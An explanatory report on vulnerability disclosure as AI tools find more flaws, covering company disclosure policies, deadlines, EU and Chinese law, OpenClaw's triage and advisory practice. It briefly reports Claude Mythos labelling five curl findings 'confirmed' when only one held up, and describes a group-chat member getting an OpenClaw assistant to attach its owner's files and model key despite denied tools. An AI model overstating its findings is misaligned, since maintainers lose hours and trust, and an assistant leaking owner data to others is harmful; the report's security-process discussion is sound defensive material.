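AI tools produce convincing reports faster than maintainers can check them. GitHub estimates that a single poor report can take hours to rule out. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a May 2026 scan of curl with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. This was a small sample from unusually well-tested code, but it shows why the model's own confirmation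 isn't enough.

Projects have tended to require human checking rather than ban AI. Under its February policy, LangChain refused all AI-generated submissions, but its current rules allow reports produced mainly by AI if someone has validated them by hand and supplied a working proof of concept. In *Raising the Bar*, GitHub's security team likewise welcomes AI-assisted reports about GitHub itself but holds the human researcher responsible for their accuracy. Stenberg says he rarely cares how someone found a flaw.

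The AI companies have written rules for reporting flaws that their own tools find in other people's software. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human security researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it. The company labels reports that came from AI and, where it has a candidate patch, includes it and marks its origin. Before sending a large number of findings to one project, it contacts the maintainers and tries to agree on a pace they can sustain. The agreed pace doesn't apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

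OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is firmer on review. It requires a security engineer to check every report from an automated system, and a second engineer to check any report that the first one wrote. Reports typically include the affected versions, the impact and steps to reproduce the flaw, with a ready-made test environment where possible. However, OpenAI makes no promise about the rate at which it sends reports. For a project with two volunteers, that rate matters more than the quality of any single report, because even fifty accurate reports in a week would overwhelm them.

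OpenAI prefers to send reports through security email addresses and GitHub's private form, and avoids public issue trackers by default. It also says it will generally follow the project's own procedure, so this default need not conflict with curl's rule for minor flaws.

Filtering can greatly reduce the load. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, still an average of 16 or 17 per project. Under GitHub's limits, a single account that the maintainers hadn't marked as trusted would need four days to send them.

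For everyone else, labelling depends on honesty. GitHub's tick box is optional, and a reporter who expects maintainers to dismiss AI findings has a reason to leave it blank. A reporter should disclose AI use anyway, particularly to a project like the Linux kernel, where AI use affects whether the report should be public. Saying what a person checked also helps, since "I reproduced this twice on a clean installation" gives a maintainer more information than the label. Valsorda doubts that outsiders can help much with triage unless the maintainers already trust them, and a stranger earns that trust through a record of honest reports.

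### Legal protection and its limits

Some security policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. In its February policy, LangChain treats research that follows the policy as authorised and promises not to start legal action against the researcher. If someone else does, LangChain will make reasonable efforts to explain that it had authorised the work, but it does not promise to pay for a lawyer.

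LangChain's safe harbour covers only researchers who follow its rules. They may test only the systems LangChain lists, must leave other people's data alone, and must stop if a test could affect other users. They may not publish anything without written permission. A reporter who gives up waiting and publishes without permission breaks the policy and probably can't rely on its protection. OpenClaw's February policy contains no safe harbour.

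Someone who downloads an open-source framework and attacks it on their own computer with their own accounts faces little legal risk, because they aren't entering anyone else's system. Testing another person's installation is legally riskier. The owners of the many OpenClaw installations that are open to the internet haven't agreed to let strangers test them, and OpenClaw's maintainers cannot agree on their behalf. A safe harbour for LangChain's software likewise wouldn't cover a customer's product built with it.

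In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research, meaning work designed to avoid harm and intended mainly to improve security. This guidance doesn't stop companies from suing, or states and other countries from applying their own laws. It also excludes people who look for flaws to extort money. Someone reporting a flaw can ask whether a project pays bounties, but should never demand payment for staying silent.

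Reporters can also give up rights by agreeing to a platform's terms. OpenSSF warns that some programmes include non-disclosure agreements, though it considers them exceptionally rare in bounty programmes for open-source software. LangChain's terms on Intigriti forbid participants to discuss a vulnerability without prior written consent, with no end date. Someone who intends to publish after a fixed number of days should settle this with LangChain in writing before reporting.

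## Setting the deadline

A reporter who plans to publish a flaw should give the maintainers a publication date in the first message. Without one, the maintainers can put off the fix indefinitely, because nobody outside the embargo knows that users are at risk. If the date is too soon, attackers may get the details before users have a fix to install.

For most of the past decade, 90 days was a common deadline. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced deadlines that will fall to 30 days for serious flaws. Since September, companies that sell software in the European Union have had legal deadlines for telling the authorities about attacks, but these don't apply to publishing flaws.

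### Where 45 and 90 days came from

The 45-day disclosure rule that CERT/CC (2000) announced on the Bugtraq mailing list remains almost unchanged in its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also will not wait indefinitely for a fix, because finders who see no prospect of publication often publish the flaw themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

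Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than ten years before adopting deadlines (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). Under that arrangement, many fixes took over six months, and some were never released.

Google (2015) counted 154 flaws that vendors had fixed after Project Zero reported them, 85% of them within the 90-day deadline. Among the 73 of these reported since 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. That second figure is biased upward because only about four and a half months had passed, so a flaw that took half a year to fix could not yet be counted.

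Project Zero's later figures cover ten years, from the introduction of a 14-day grace period in February 2015 to July 2025.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed it within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Vendor fixed it in the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Project Zero published it without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Project Zero adds the first two rows together and reports that vendors fixed 96.9% of flaws under deadline. To get the grace period, a vendor had to commit to a fix within 14 days after the deadline. Vendors used it for about one flaw in eight, though some presumably could have finished sooner and timed their releases to use the extra days.

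The figures show that vendors usually met the deadline, but not that the deadline made them faster. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but it gives no comparison with vendors who had no deadline. In economic research, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that vendors patch faster once a flaw is public, which makes it more plausible that the deadline sped vendors up.

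Project Zero argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws does little to help attackers. Its reports typically cover one flaw in a chain, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably find a replacement. But it concedes that some attackers wait for published design and logic flaws that take little extra work to exploit. Many flaws in agent frameworks are like this; the marimo attacker, for example, needed only a single connection. Project Zero's argument is therefore much weaker for an agent framework than for a phone's operating system.

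In 2021 Project Zero adopted a policy called "90+30". If a vendor met the 90-day deadline, Project Zero held back the technical details for another 30 days so that users could install the patch (Willis, 2021). Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would publicly name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report. He wanted to help companies that build on other people's code and have to pass fixes on to their own customers.

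CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* warns against hinting at unpublished flaws, because a skilled person who knows which feature is flawed can often find the flaw. Project Zero thinks a notice that a flaw exists gives little away, since all complex software has flaws. That argument is reasonable for Android but weaker for a small agent framework, which has much less code to search.

### The deadlines announced in November 2026

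On 13 November Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it. The deadline is 90 days for now, and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero no longer allows the additional 30 days or the grace period.

Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, fixing a flaw early no longer brings publication forward. In the policy's example, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the details still come out on day 90, so users have 43 days to install it first. If a vendor takes the full 90 days, users have no time to install the patch before the details are published.

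Project Zero publishes after 7 days if attackers are using the flaw against real users. It also publishes early if the vendor asks, or if someone else has already released the details. It has granted exceptions to delay publication only five times in twelve years, for ten flaws or groups of flaws. The longest exception was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which it disclosed after 216 days.

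Silvanovich's main reason for the change is the higher risk of rediscovery. Project Zero also finds too many flaws to keep negotiating with each vendor over whether a fix is complete or an extension is due, whereas both sides can automate the handling of a fixed date.

Project Zero's deadline doesn't depend on severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw does, but not how likely attackers are to find it. However, the risk to users depends on both, and maintainers who don't have time for every report have to prioritize. The argument suits Project Zero because it reports only flaws with a substantial effect. A reporter who also sends minor flaws has good reason to allow more time for those.

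Anthropic sets its deadlines by severity. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Silvanovich's announcement, covers reports the company sends from 1 January 2027. High and critical flaws get 30 days instead of 90, and all others get 45 days. Flaws under active attack still get 7 days. Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines. Silvanovich doesn't say which deadline applies to Project Zero reports open on 2 February, so a maintainer who receives one in January should ask.

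Anthropic's policy also allows extensions. Maintainers who are making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are exploiting the flaw. Anthropic agrees a separate timetable with the vendor when a fix requires a change to a standard, or when the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure. If Anthropic and the maintainers disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainers' rating, which could give them 15 more days for a borderline flaw such as OpenClaw's "echo" bug.

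Anthropic describes these deadlines as targets. It has not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, under its old 90-day deadline, and is now giving their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Waiting may have protected users, but maintainers will take a 30-day deadline less seriously if Anthropic often lets it pass. Google likewise wrote in its 2015 post that deadlines are most effective when reporters enforce them consistently.

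The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz notes that Anthropic has not specified a deadline for these findings.

Anthropic argues that the 90-day norm rested on two assumptions that no longer hold: that fixes are written at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. Models now help write fixes, and the company is seeing more flaws rediscovered as models improve. It doesn't publish a rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is better supported than 20 or 45.

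OpenAI does not commit to a fixed timeline. Under its September 2025 policy, it usually publishes only if the vendor or maintainer agrees. It may publish without agreement if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, nobody responds, or the maintainers have not acted "with appropriate diligence". Volunteer maintainers may get more time, but they can't plan around a date because OpenAI decides what counts as diligence. CERT/CC recommends that reporters and vendors declare their timing in advance to avoid surprises. OpenAI wrote its policy more than a year before the other two companies changed theirs, and it expects to revise the policy substantially.

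### Objections to shorter deadlines

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried mainly that cutting the disclosure deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepted this concern and lowered the deadline in steps.

The vendors also warned that staff would fix flaws with short deadlines before more serious flaws without them. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have already prioritised its reports at the expense of others. It wants more reporters to set deadlines, so that vendors have to prioritise by impact and invest enough to fix everything important in time. That may work for a company that can hire more people, but volunteers whose reports all carry a 30-day deadline may miss many of the deadlines.

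Some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they consider impossible. Project Zero's compliance figures don't settle this, because they don't show how many flaws vendors fixed within 60 days, let alone 30.

For a volunteer project, the number of reports can matter as much as the deadline. Suppose two maintainers can fix two serious flaws a week, and a company sends them twenty on the same day. With a 90-day deadline, they can finish all twenty in ten weeks. With a 30-day deadline, they can fix about eight, and the other twelve become public without a fix. If the company sends two a week instead, the maintainers can meet either deadline.

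Anthropic admits that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and relies on its agreed pace and suggested patches to ease it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects but had confirmed patches for only 629, or 12%. This figure doesn't show how many deadlines maintainers missed, because the remaining vulnerabilities may include recent findings and flaws that maintainers have fixed without Anthropic confirming it.

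### When a short deadline protects users

A short deadline helps users if it makes enough maintainers work faster. Suppose the maintainers would take 50 days to fix a flaw without a deadline. Under a 30-day deadline, they either finish on day 30 or still take 50 days, in which case the flaw is public and unfixed for 20 days.

The formula given earlier for a private report, D − (1 − e^(−λD))/λ, gives the average number of days an attacker knows about the flaw while users have no fix. The table applies it to three possible rates of independent discovery by attackers. For a missed deadline, the table adds the 20 public days, assuming attacks begin immediately. The last column shows how often the deadline must lead to a fix by day 30 to reduce the average exposure.

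| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw | No deadline, fix on day 50 | Deadline met on day 30 | Deadline missed, fix on day 50 | Deadline must work in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in 30 days | 20.4 days | 8.4 days | 28.4 days | 40% of cases |
| A tenth of that daily rate | 2.8 days | 1.0 day | 21.0 days | 91% of cases |
| 20% a year | 0.8 days | 0.3 days | 20.3 days | 98% of cases |

In the first row, meeting the deadline cuts exposure by 12 days and missing it adds 8, so a deadline reduces exposure on average if maintainers meet it more than 40% of the time. In the second row, rediscovery is just as fast, but only one in ten of the people who rediscover the flaw is an attacker, so maintainers have to meet the deadline almost every time for it to help.

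The case for a 30-day deadline depends on how quickly attackers find the same flaws, and most of the evidence that flaws are being rediscovered faster comes from people who report what they find. A short deadline is easier to defend if maintainers who have nearly finished a fix can get an extension, because this avoids the most harmful outcome, publishing the flaw just before the fix is ready. Anthropic allows such an extension, but Project Zero no longer does.

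CERT/CC doesn't think any single deadline suits every flaw. It accepts delay if the vendor is making progress in good faith, and early publication if attackers know about the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. It also points out that attackers are not party to an embargo and can end it at any time.

A reporter without a standing policy could allow 30 days for a severe flaw that an ordinary AI scan can find, and offer 14 more days if the maintainers have a draft fix and a release date. Someone else is less likely to find a flaw that took weeks of specialist work to discover, so 90 days is still reasonable if the repair is difficult.

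### Legal deadlines

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to notify the authorities about flaws that attackers are already using. A manufacturer, in this context, is someone who supplies software or connected devices in the EU as a commercial activity. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and they also cover products that were already on the market. The manufacturer must send:

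- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about them
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, with a final report due one month after the 72-hour notification. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting says these notifications go to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Notifying them doesn't make the flaw public. The national team can delay sharing a notification with other countries, for instance during coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves, but the Act doesn't specify how many hours it has to do so.

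Reliable evidence of an attack starts these deadlines, so a reporter who has it should put it at the top of the report. An ordinary private report of a flaw that nobody is exploiting doesn't start any of them.

Whether the Act applies to an open-source framework depends on how people make money from it.

| Who is involved | Duty to report attacks |
|---|---|
| Volunteers who publish a framework without monetising it | None |
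| Someone who contributes code to another person's project | None |
| A foundation that supports a free framework intended for commercial use | From 11 December 2027 |
| A company that sells a framework | Since 11 September 2026 |

The foundation is an "open-source software steward". Stewards are legal persons, such as foundations or companies, that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use and play a main part in keeping it going. An individual volunteer is therefore not a steward. Stewards also need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined under the Act, according to the European Commission. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the later starting date for their reporting duties.

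A project can become commercial without charging for its software. Under the Act, it may qualify if it charges more than cost for support, or if it accepts donations that exceed its costs with the intention of making a profit. Open Source For You reports that the Commission's guidance also counts paid enterprise editions, and donations that users effectively have to make to get essential updates. Company funding alone doesn't make a project commercial.

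A free framework run by volunteers on modest donations is therefore outside the Act. A company that sells an assistant built on that framework is a manufacturer, and has 24 hours to send its warning once it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the assistant. The volunteers have no duty under the Act to help the company, but they should expect urgent questions from it. The Act also lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily without taking on new obligations, although ENISA's platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet.

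China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021, require companies that supply software or hardware in China to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. People in China who find flaws generally may not publish them before a fix is available. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's supplier.

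The Chinese regulations do not explicitly exempt non-commercial open-source software, but a volunteer project run from another country probably has no reporting duty under them. A researcher in China could apparently report a flaw to that project's maintainers, but sending the details to CERT/CC would be legally risky.

### One flaw on the calendar

Suppose someone reports the flaw in Porter, the invented framework whose guests could read the owner's files, on Monday 1 March 2027. If the maintainers haven't released a fix, it becomes public on these dates:

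| Situation | Anthropic's rule | Project Zero's rule | 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 31 March | 30 April | 30 May |
| Medium severity | 15 April | 30 April | 30 May |
| High severity, 14-day extension | 14 April | No extension | 13 June, if the reporter allows it |
| Medium severity, 14-day extension | 29 April | No extension | 13 June, if the reporter allows it |
| Under attack when reported | 8 March, or 15 March if extended | 8 March | Usually much sooner than 30 May |

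The day of the week matters too. The deadline under Google's company-wide policy, 30 May 2027, is a Sunday, and the next day is a US public holiday. The policy moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or US holiday to the next working day, so this one would move to Tuesday 1 June. Project Zero's deadline, 30 April, is a Friday. If Porter's maintainers still had no fix, the details would be public going into the weekend. The maintainers could ask Project Zero to publish a few days earlier, but they couldn't expect a delay.

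If the maintainers instead release a fix on 20 March, Anthropic can announce the flaw immediately, though it would generally hold back the full technical details until 19 April. Project Zero would still publish on 30 April unless the maintainers asked for an earlier date.

Attacks might also begin during the embargo. Suppose that on 10 March, with no fix released, the reporter sends Porter's maintainers logs proving that someone is using the flaw to steal files. Anthropic's target becomes seven days, presumably counted from that day, which gives 17 March, or 24 March with an extension. Google considers seven days too short for some vendors to produce an update, but long enough to publish advice such as switching off a service.

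If a company sells Porter in the EU, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Thursday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Saturday. If it releases a fix on 16 March, the final report is due by 30 March. If Porter is a free volunteer project, these deadlines don't apply, and its maintainers can spend the first few hours telling owners to turn off guest access.

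## Sorting reports, fixing the flaw and announcing it

Maintainers who receive a report must decide whether the flaw is real and, if it is, fix it without showing attackers where it is. They must also make sure users hear about the fix, which became harder in 2026 because GitHub fell weeks behind in reviewing advisories.

### Triage at OpenClaw

OpenClaw received 1,309 vulnerability reports through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026. By the end of that period, it had published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid, leaving 28 undecided.

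| Severity on the report | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 (87%) |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 (54%) |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 | 746 (57%) |

Reports marked critical were much more likely to be invalid than other reports. The maintainers still have to read them all, because 14 were real and presumably among the project's worst flaws. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, used to stop all other work for a security report until he had reproduced the flaw, patched it and released the fix. He writes that doing this five times a year was annoying, but "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

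A written trust model makes these decisions faster. If someone reports that a plugin can read the owner's files, the maintainer can cite the line in SECURITY.md that treats plugins as trusted code and close the report. Without that line, the maintainer would have to decide whether the design is acceptable, defend that decision to a reporter who may disagree, and perhaps repeat the process when someone else reports the same behavior.

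The policy also shifts work to the reporter. Besides the usual contents of a report, OpenClaw asks for the exact file and lines at fault and an explanation of why none of the exclusions applies.

OpenClaw also sets rules for the AI agents that help with triage. *security-triage* lets an agent close a report only if the report duplicates a known issue, doesn't match how the released software behaves, falls outside the security policy, or describes a flaw that the maintainers fixed before any release contained it. An agent may not close a report just because the development code has a fix, since people who run the latest release would still be exposed.

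OpenSSF advises maintainers to explain each rejection, in case they have misunderstood the report. If a report is unclear, they can ask what an attacker could ultimately do if the code stayed as it is.

OpenClaw reported these figures itself, and some of the reports it counts as invalid may describe real flaws, because the policy lets maintainers close a report as invalid if it lacks a required item. Outsiders can't check a sample, because reports that OpenClaw closes on GitHub normally stay private. curl, by contrast, publishes every report after handling it, valid or not.

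At least one reporter disputes OpenClaw's decision to close a report. *OpenClaw MEDIA* (Gong, 2026) describes a flaw that let any member of a group chat get an OpenClaw assistant to attach files from its owner's machine to a reply, including the owner's key for the model provider. Gong reported this privately on 21 March. The next day Steinberger reduced the number of folders the assistant could attach files from, and the change went out in a release on 23 March. OpenClaw then closed the report as "not a vulnerability, out of scope". According to Gong, nobody mentioned the change, and Gong learned of it on 25 March when the attack no longer worked.

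Under OpenClaw's trust model, everyone who can message an assistant shares its tools, which gives the maintainers some basis for closing the report. But Gong had configured the assistant to deny every tool, and it still sent the files. The maintainers could argue that the tool policy didn't cover attaching a file because that isn't technically a tool call, but an owner who had denied every tool would hardly expect that distinction. If Gong's account is accurate, the flaw deserved an advisory. This one dispute doesn't show how many of the other 745 closures were wrong.

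### Fixing a flaw in secret

OpenSSF recommends keeping the report within a small team. In a small project, the team can be all the maintainers. For larger projects, OpenSSF recommends three to seven people, at least two of them with permission to create advisories.

On GitHub, the team uses the draft advisory to create a temporary private fork, a copy of the repository that only people with access to the draft can see. They write the fix there, merge it into the public code and publish the advisory.

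The secrecy makes mistakes more likely. The project's automated tests don't run on a fix made in the private fork, and its branch protection rules don't apply when the team merges the fix, according to GitHub's *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability*. For example, the team can merge the fix without a second person's approval even if the project requires it for every change. OpenClaw normally runs end-to-end agent tests on every proposed change, but for a fix in a private fork, the maintainers have to remember to run those tests on their own machines.

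The fix can leak at several points. A developer might push the code to a public copy of the repository to get the automated tests to run, and so publish it. Anyone the team brings in to help can pass on the details, and an impressive record of contributions is weak evidence that a stranger is trustworthy. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), OpenClaw maintainer Vincent Koc describes people copying other contributors' proposed changes to raise their own count of accepted changes, which the project displayed on a badge.

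The most predictable leak comes when the team merges the fix, because the public can then read it. If the release isn't ready, attackers can study the fix before users can install it. Aqua Security's *50 shades of vulnerabilities uncovering flaws in open source vulnerability disclosure* describes this gap in the case of Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library. A maintainer posted the fix in a public pull request on 30 November, and the first official release containing it came out on 6 December. After the cohttp fix, Madhavapeddy saw probes within about ten minutes.

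Watching for such fixes now takes little effort. The security researcher who blogs as Spaceraccoon built a tool that uses a language model to check each new code change in ten open-source projects for signs of a security fix. In three months, it caught 35 flaws an average of two days before their CVE records were published. For a flaw in the web server nginx, the lead was only about 30 minutes, according to *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert*. The tool also raised false alarms, so an attacker using something similar would still have to sort the results.

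Some maintainers try to hide a fix by describing it neutrally. In an April 2026 discussion on the oss-security mailing list, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that he now leaves unneeded details out of commit messages (the notes that accompany code changes), then merges and releases the fix. Yves-Alexis Perez (2026), who works on Debian, replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that this also hides security fixes from people who build on the software. Debian's volunteers can't study every change in every project they package, and they already miss some fixes when nobody warns them.

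Perez's objection has grown stronger as models have improved. A bland commit message can fool a busy person who reads only the messages, but a model can read the code itself. Distributors could run similar models, but they would have to check thousands of packages, while an attacker can pick a few. A neutral message is easiest to defend for the hours between merging a fix and releasing it, provided that a clear advisory follows.

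An article from the RSA Conference, a security industry event, recommends reconsidering the embargo and publishing an interim advisory if a fix has to appear in public well before a release. The advisory would name the affected component and versions and give the status of the fix. Users could then switch off the feature while they wait.

### Advance notice and release: curl's sequence

curl limits how long a serious fix is visible before the release. For a flaw that its maintainers rate high or critical (they handle lesser ones in public), the steps are:

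1. The security team and the reporter work on the fix in a private branch. The team drafts the advisory and gives the flaw a CVE number, which curl has the authority to assign itself.
2. No more than seven days before the release, the team sends the draft advisory and the patch to a private mailing list for companies and volunteers who distribute Linux.
3. No more than 48 hours before the release, the team merges the fix into the public code and uses the remaining time for final tests and reviews.
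4. The team releases the new version and announces the flaw on curl's website and mailing lists.
5. The team makes the original report public.

The notice in step 2 lets distributors prepare their own packages so that their users can update on the day of the release. According to curl, the limit is seven days because the mailing list doesn't accept longer embargoes. OpenSSF gives the list's maximum as 14 days, with less than 7 preferred, so an embargo of under a week meets both limits.

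Step 3 gives the fix the public testing it missed, but 48 hours is as long as the average lead of Spaceraccoon's tool. A project that can finish its checks in a few hours should merge the fix on the day of the release.

The Linux list is less useful for most agent frameworks. People usually get OpenClaw from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, rather than from their Linux distribution. Companies that run a framework for customers who can't update it themselves have the best claim to early notice. OpenSSF suggests telling such providers between 1 and 30 working days ahead, depending on how hard the patch is to install. The notice should include the CVE number, the affected versions, the release date and how the patch will arrive.

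OpenSSF also asks projects to publish the conditions for joining the early-warning list. Otherwise early warning can become a favour for well-connected companies. OpenClaw has a direct line for sharing vulnerability information with the internal security team of Tencent, a Chinese technology company that supplies some of OpenClaw's maintainers. Steinberger doesn't say whether Tencent learns about flaws before other companies.

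### What an advisory contains

OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026) is a good example of a complete advisory. It describes a flaw in OpenClaw's allowlist mode, which lets the owner mark programs as safe to run without approval. OpenClaw still blocks dangerous options of those programs. For "sort", which puts lines of text in order, OpenClaw checked only for the full name of each forbidden option. But "sort" also accepts abbreviated names, so a command with an abbreviated forbidden option could run without approval.

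| Part of the advisory | What it contains here | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Package | "openclaw" on npm | Check whether it is installed |
| Affected versions | Up to 2026.2.22-2 | Compare with the installed version |
| Fixed version | 2026.2.23 | Install it, or a later one |
| Conditions | Allowlist mode, prompts for unlisted commands, and "sort" marked as safe | Rule out installations with other settings |
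| Root cause | The check compared exact names and let unknown options through | Look for the same mistake elsewhere |
| Fix | The identifier of the code change | Check the repair or apply it to an older version |
| Severity | 8.8 under CVSS version 3 and 8.7 under version 4, both high | Decide how soon to update |
| Type of weakness | Two entries from a standard catalogue (CWE), for an incomplete list of forbidden inputs and for incorrect authorisation | Group it with similar flaws |
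| Credit | The reporter's account name | See who found it |

An owner learns more from the conditions than from the score. OpenClaw's current default is to run every command without asking, which leaves no approval step for an attacker to bypass. The flaw therefore affected only owners who had chosen a stricter setting.

GitHub's staff check advisories before adding them to the reviewed part of its database. Madison Ficorilli, who leads that work, explains in GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) that reviewing a complete advisory takes only minutes. If the range of affected versions is missing, staff have to reconstruct it from the project's code changes and release history. Maintainers should give the package's name exactly as it appears in the registry, because automatic alerts depend on matching it. They should also list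 every affected package separately and give a value for every CVSS metric, not just a severity rating such as "high".

Detailed advisories help defenders find related flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* used 229 OpenClaw advisories to write rules for two source-code scanners. In a test on 217 other advisories, the rules raised the share of known flaws found from 21.7% to 66.8% for one scanner and from 13.8% to 75.1% for the other. On live code, the rules raised so many false alarms that people had to do a lot of checking by hand. An attacker could write the same rules from the same advisories, but the maintainers can check and repair everything the rules find at once.

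### Advisories without a CVE number

A maintainer can publish an advisory on GitHub without asking anyone. To get a CVE number as well, the maintainer has to apply for one, supply the data in the right form and wait, and many projects don't bother. Many companies rely on scanners that compare their software with CVE records, and these scanners may not report a flaw that has only a GitHub identifier, according to Gooding (2026) in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*.

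OpenClaw turned this into a public dispute. It published more than 200 advisories within about three weeks in February 2026, and by early March 170 of them had no CVE number. VulnCheck, which can assign the numbers, called "dibs" on all 170, an informal way for one organisation to tell the others that it intends to assess a flaw and may give it a number. VulnCheck said that clients had asked about the flaws and that it wanted them numbered before attackers used them. It also had a commercial interest, because it sells vulnerability information.

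VulnCheck had contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not reply, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE, which administers the CVE programme, rejected VulnCheck's mass request on procedural grounds. Its representative said dibs can be used to claim only an individual vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, not a whole supplier. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format.

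Josh Bressers, the security executive who criticises embargoes, called MITRE's position pedantic because somebody was offering to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads security research at CIRCL, a computer emergency response centre in Luxembourg, asked why anyone needed CVE numbers for flaws that GitHub already documented publicly. He would prefer many equal sources to one central list. Bressers agreed this may be the long-term direction, but said many organisations still ignore anything without a CVE number.

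Dulaunoy's model already works for organisations with the staff to follow several databases. On 6 April, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warned about a group of OpenClaw flaws, citing GitHub's advisories. It began adding CVE numbers two weeks later, according to the revision history of its *OpenClaw* (2026). Bressers has the better argument for companies whose scanners need a CVE number, because they would have lost those two weeks.

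VulnCheck did assign individual CVE numbers to OpenClaw flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved one number on 27 February and published the record on 5 March, around the time of the dispute. It was still assigning numbers to OpenClaw flaws in June.

Even a good GitHub advisory may take weeks to reach users. Dependabot, GitHub's service for warning projects about vulnerable packages they use, sends alerts only for advisories that GitHub has reviewed. Repository advisories rose from about 650 a week in January 2026 to more than 5,000 a week in May. GitHub reviewed and published a record 1,560 in May, over five times its usual monthly number, and still fell behind. It says it prioritizes critical issues.

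Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, found that the median time between a project publishing an advisory and GitHub publishing the reviewed version rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. Attackers can read the project's advisory during those weeks, and they needed less than a day to attack Langflow. Maintainers of agent frameworks should therefore also announce serious flaws through their own release notes, mailing lists and chat channels. This especially matters to people who installed an assistant as a finished program, because Dependabot only checks code repositories.

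### How often coding agents help with fixes

Segal and colleagues also looked for signs that AI coding agents had taken part in security fixes. They collected all 35,774 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database on 23 September 2026. OpenClaw had 629, more than any other project. They searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for known agent accounts, commit messages crediting an agent, and files that give agents instructions or settings. They counted an advisory only if it linked to a code change with one of these signs.

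The search found 498 advisories. The researchers removed 29 because the "Devin" credited in them was a person, not the coding agent of that name. Of the remaining 469 advisories, 448 credited an agent directly. In the other 21, the linked change had only added instructions or settings for an agent, which doesn't show that the agent worked on the fix.

| Period | Share of reviewed advisories linked to a coding agent |
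|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 1.0% |
| January to September 2026 | 4.1% |
| July to September 2026, by month | 6.4% to 9.9% |

Claude appeared in 306 of the 448 advisories with a direct credit, GitHub's Copilot in 57 and Cursor in 42. These numbers partly reflect which tools add a credit automatically. The share of fixes involving AI is probably higher, because developers can leave the credit out and some ways of merging code remove it. But an advisory may link to a test or a release note as well as the fix, so a few of the credits may not be for the fix.

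Fifty-three percent of the flaws were of high or critical severity, close to the 50% for other advisories from the same months. Developers evidently use agents to repair serious flaws as well as minor ones.

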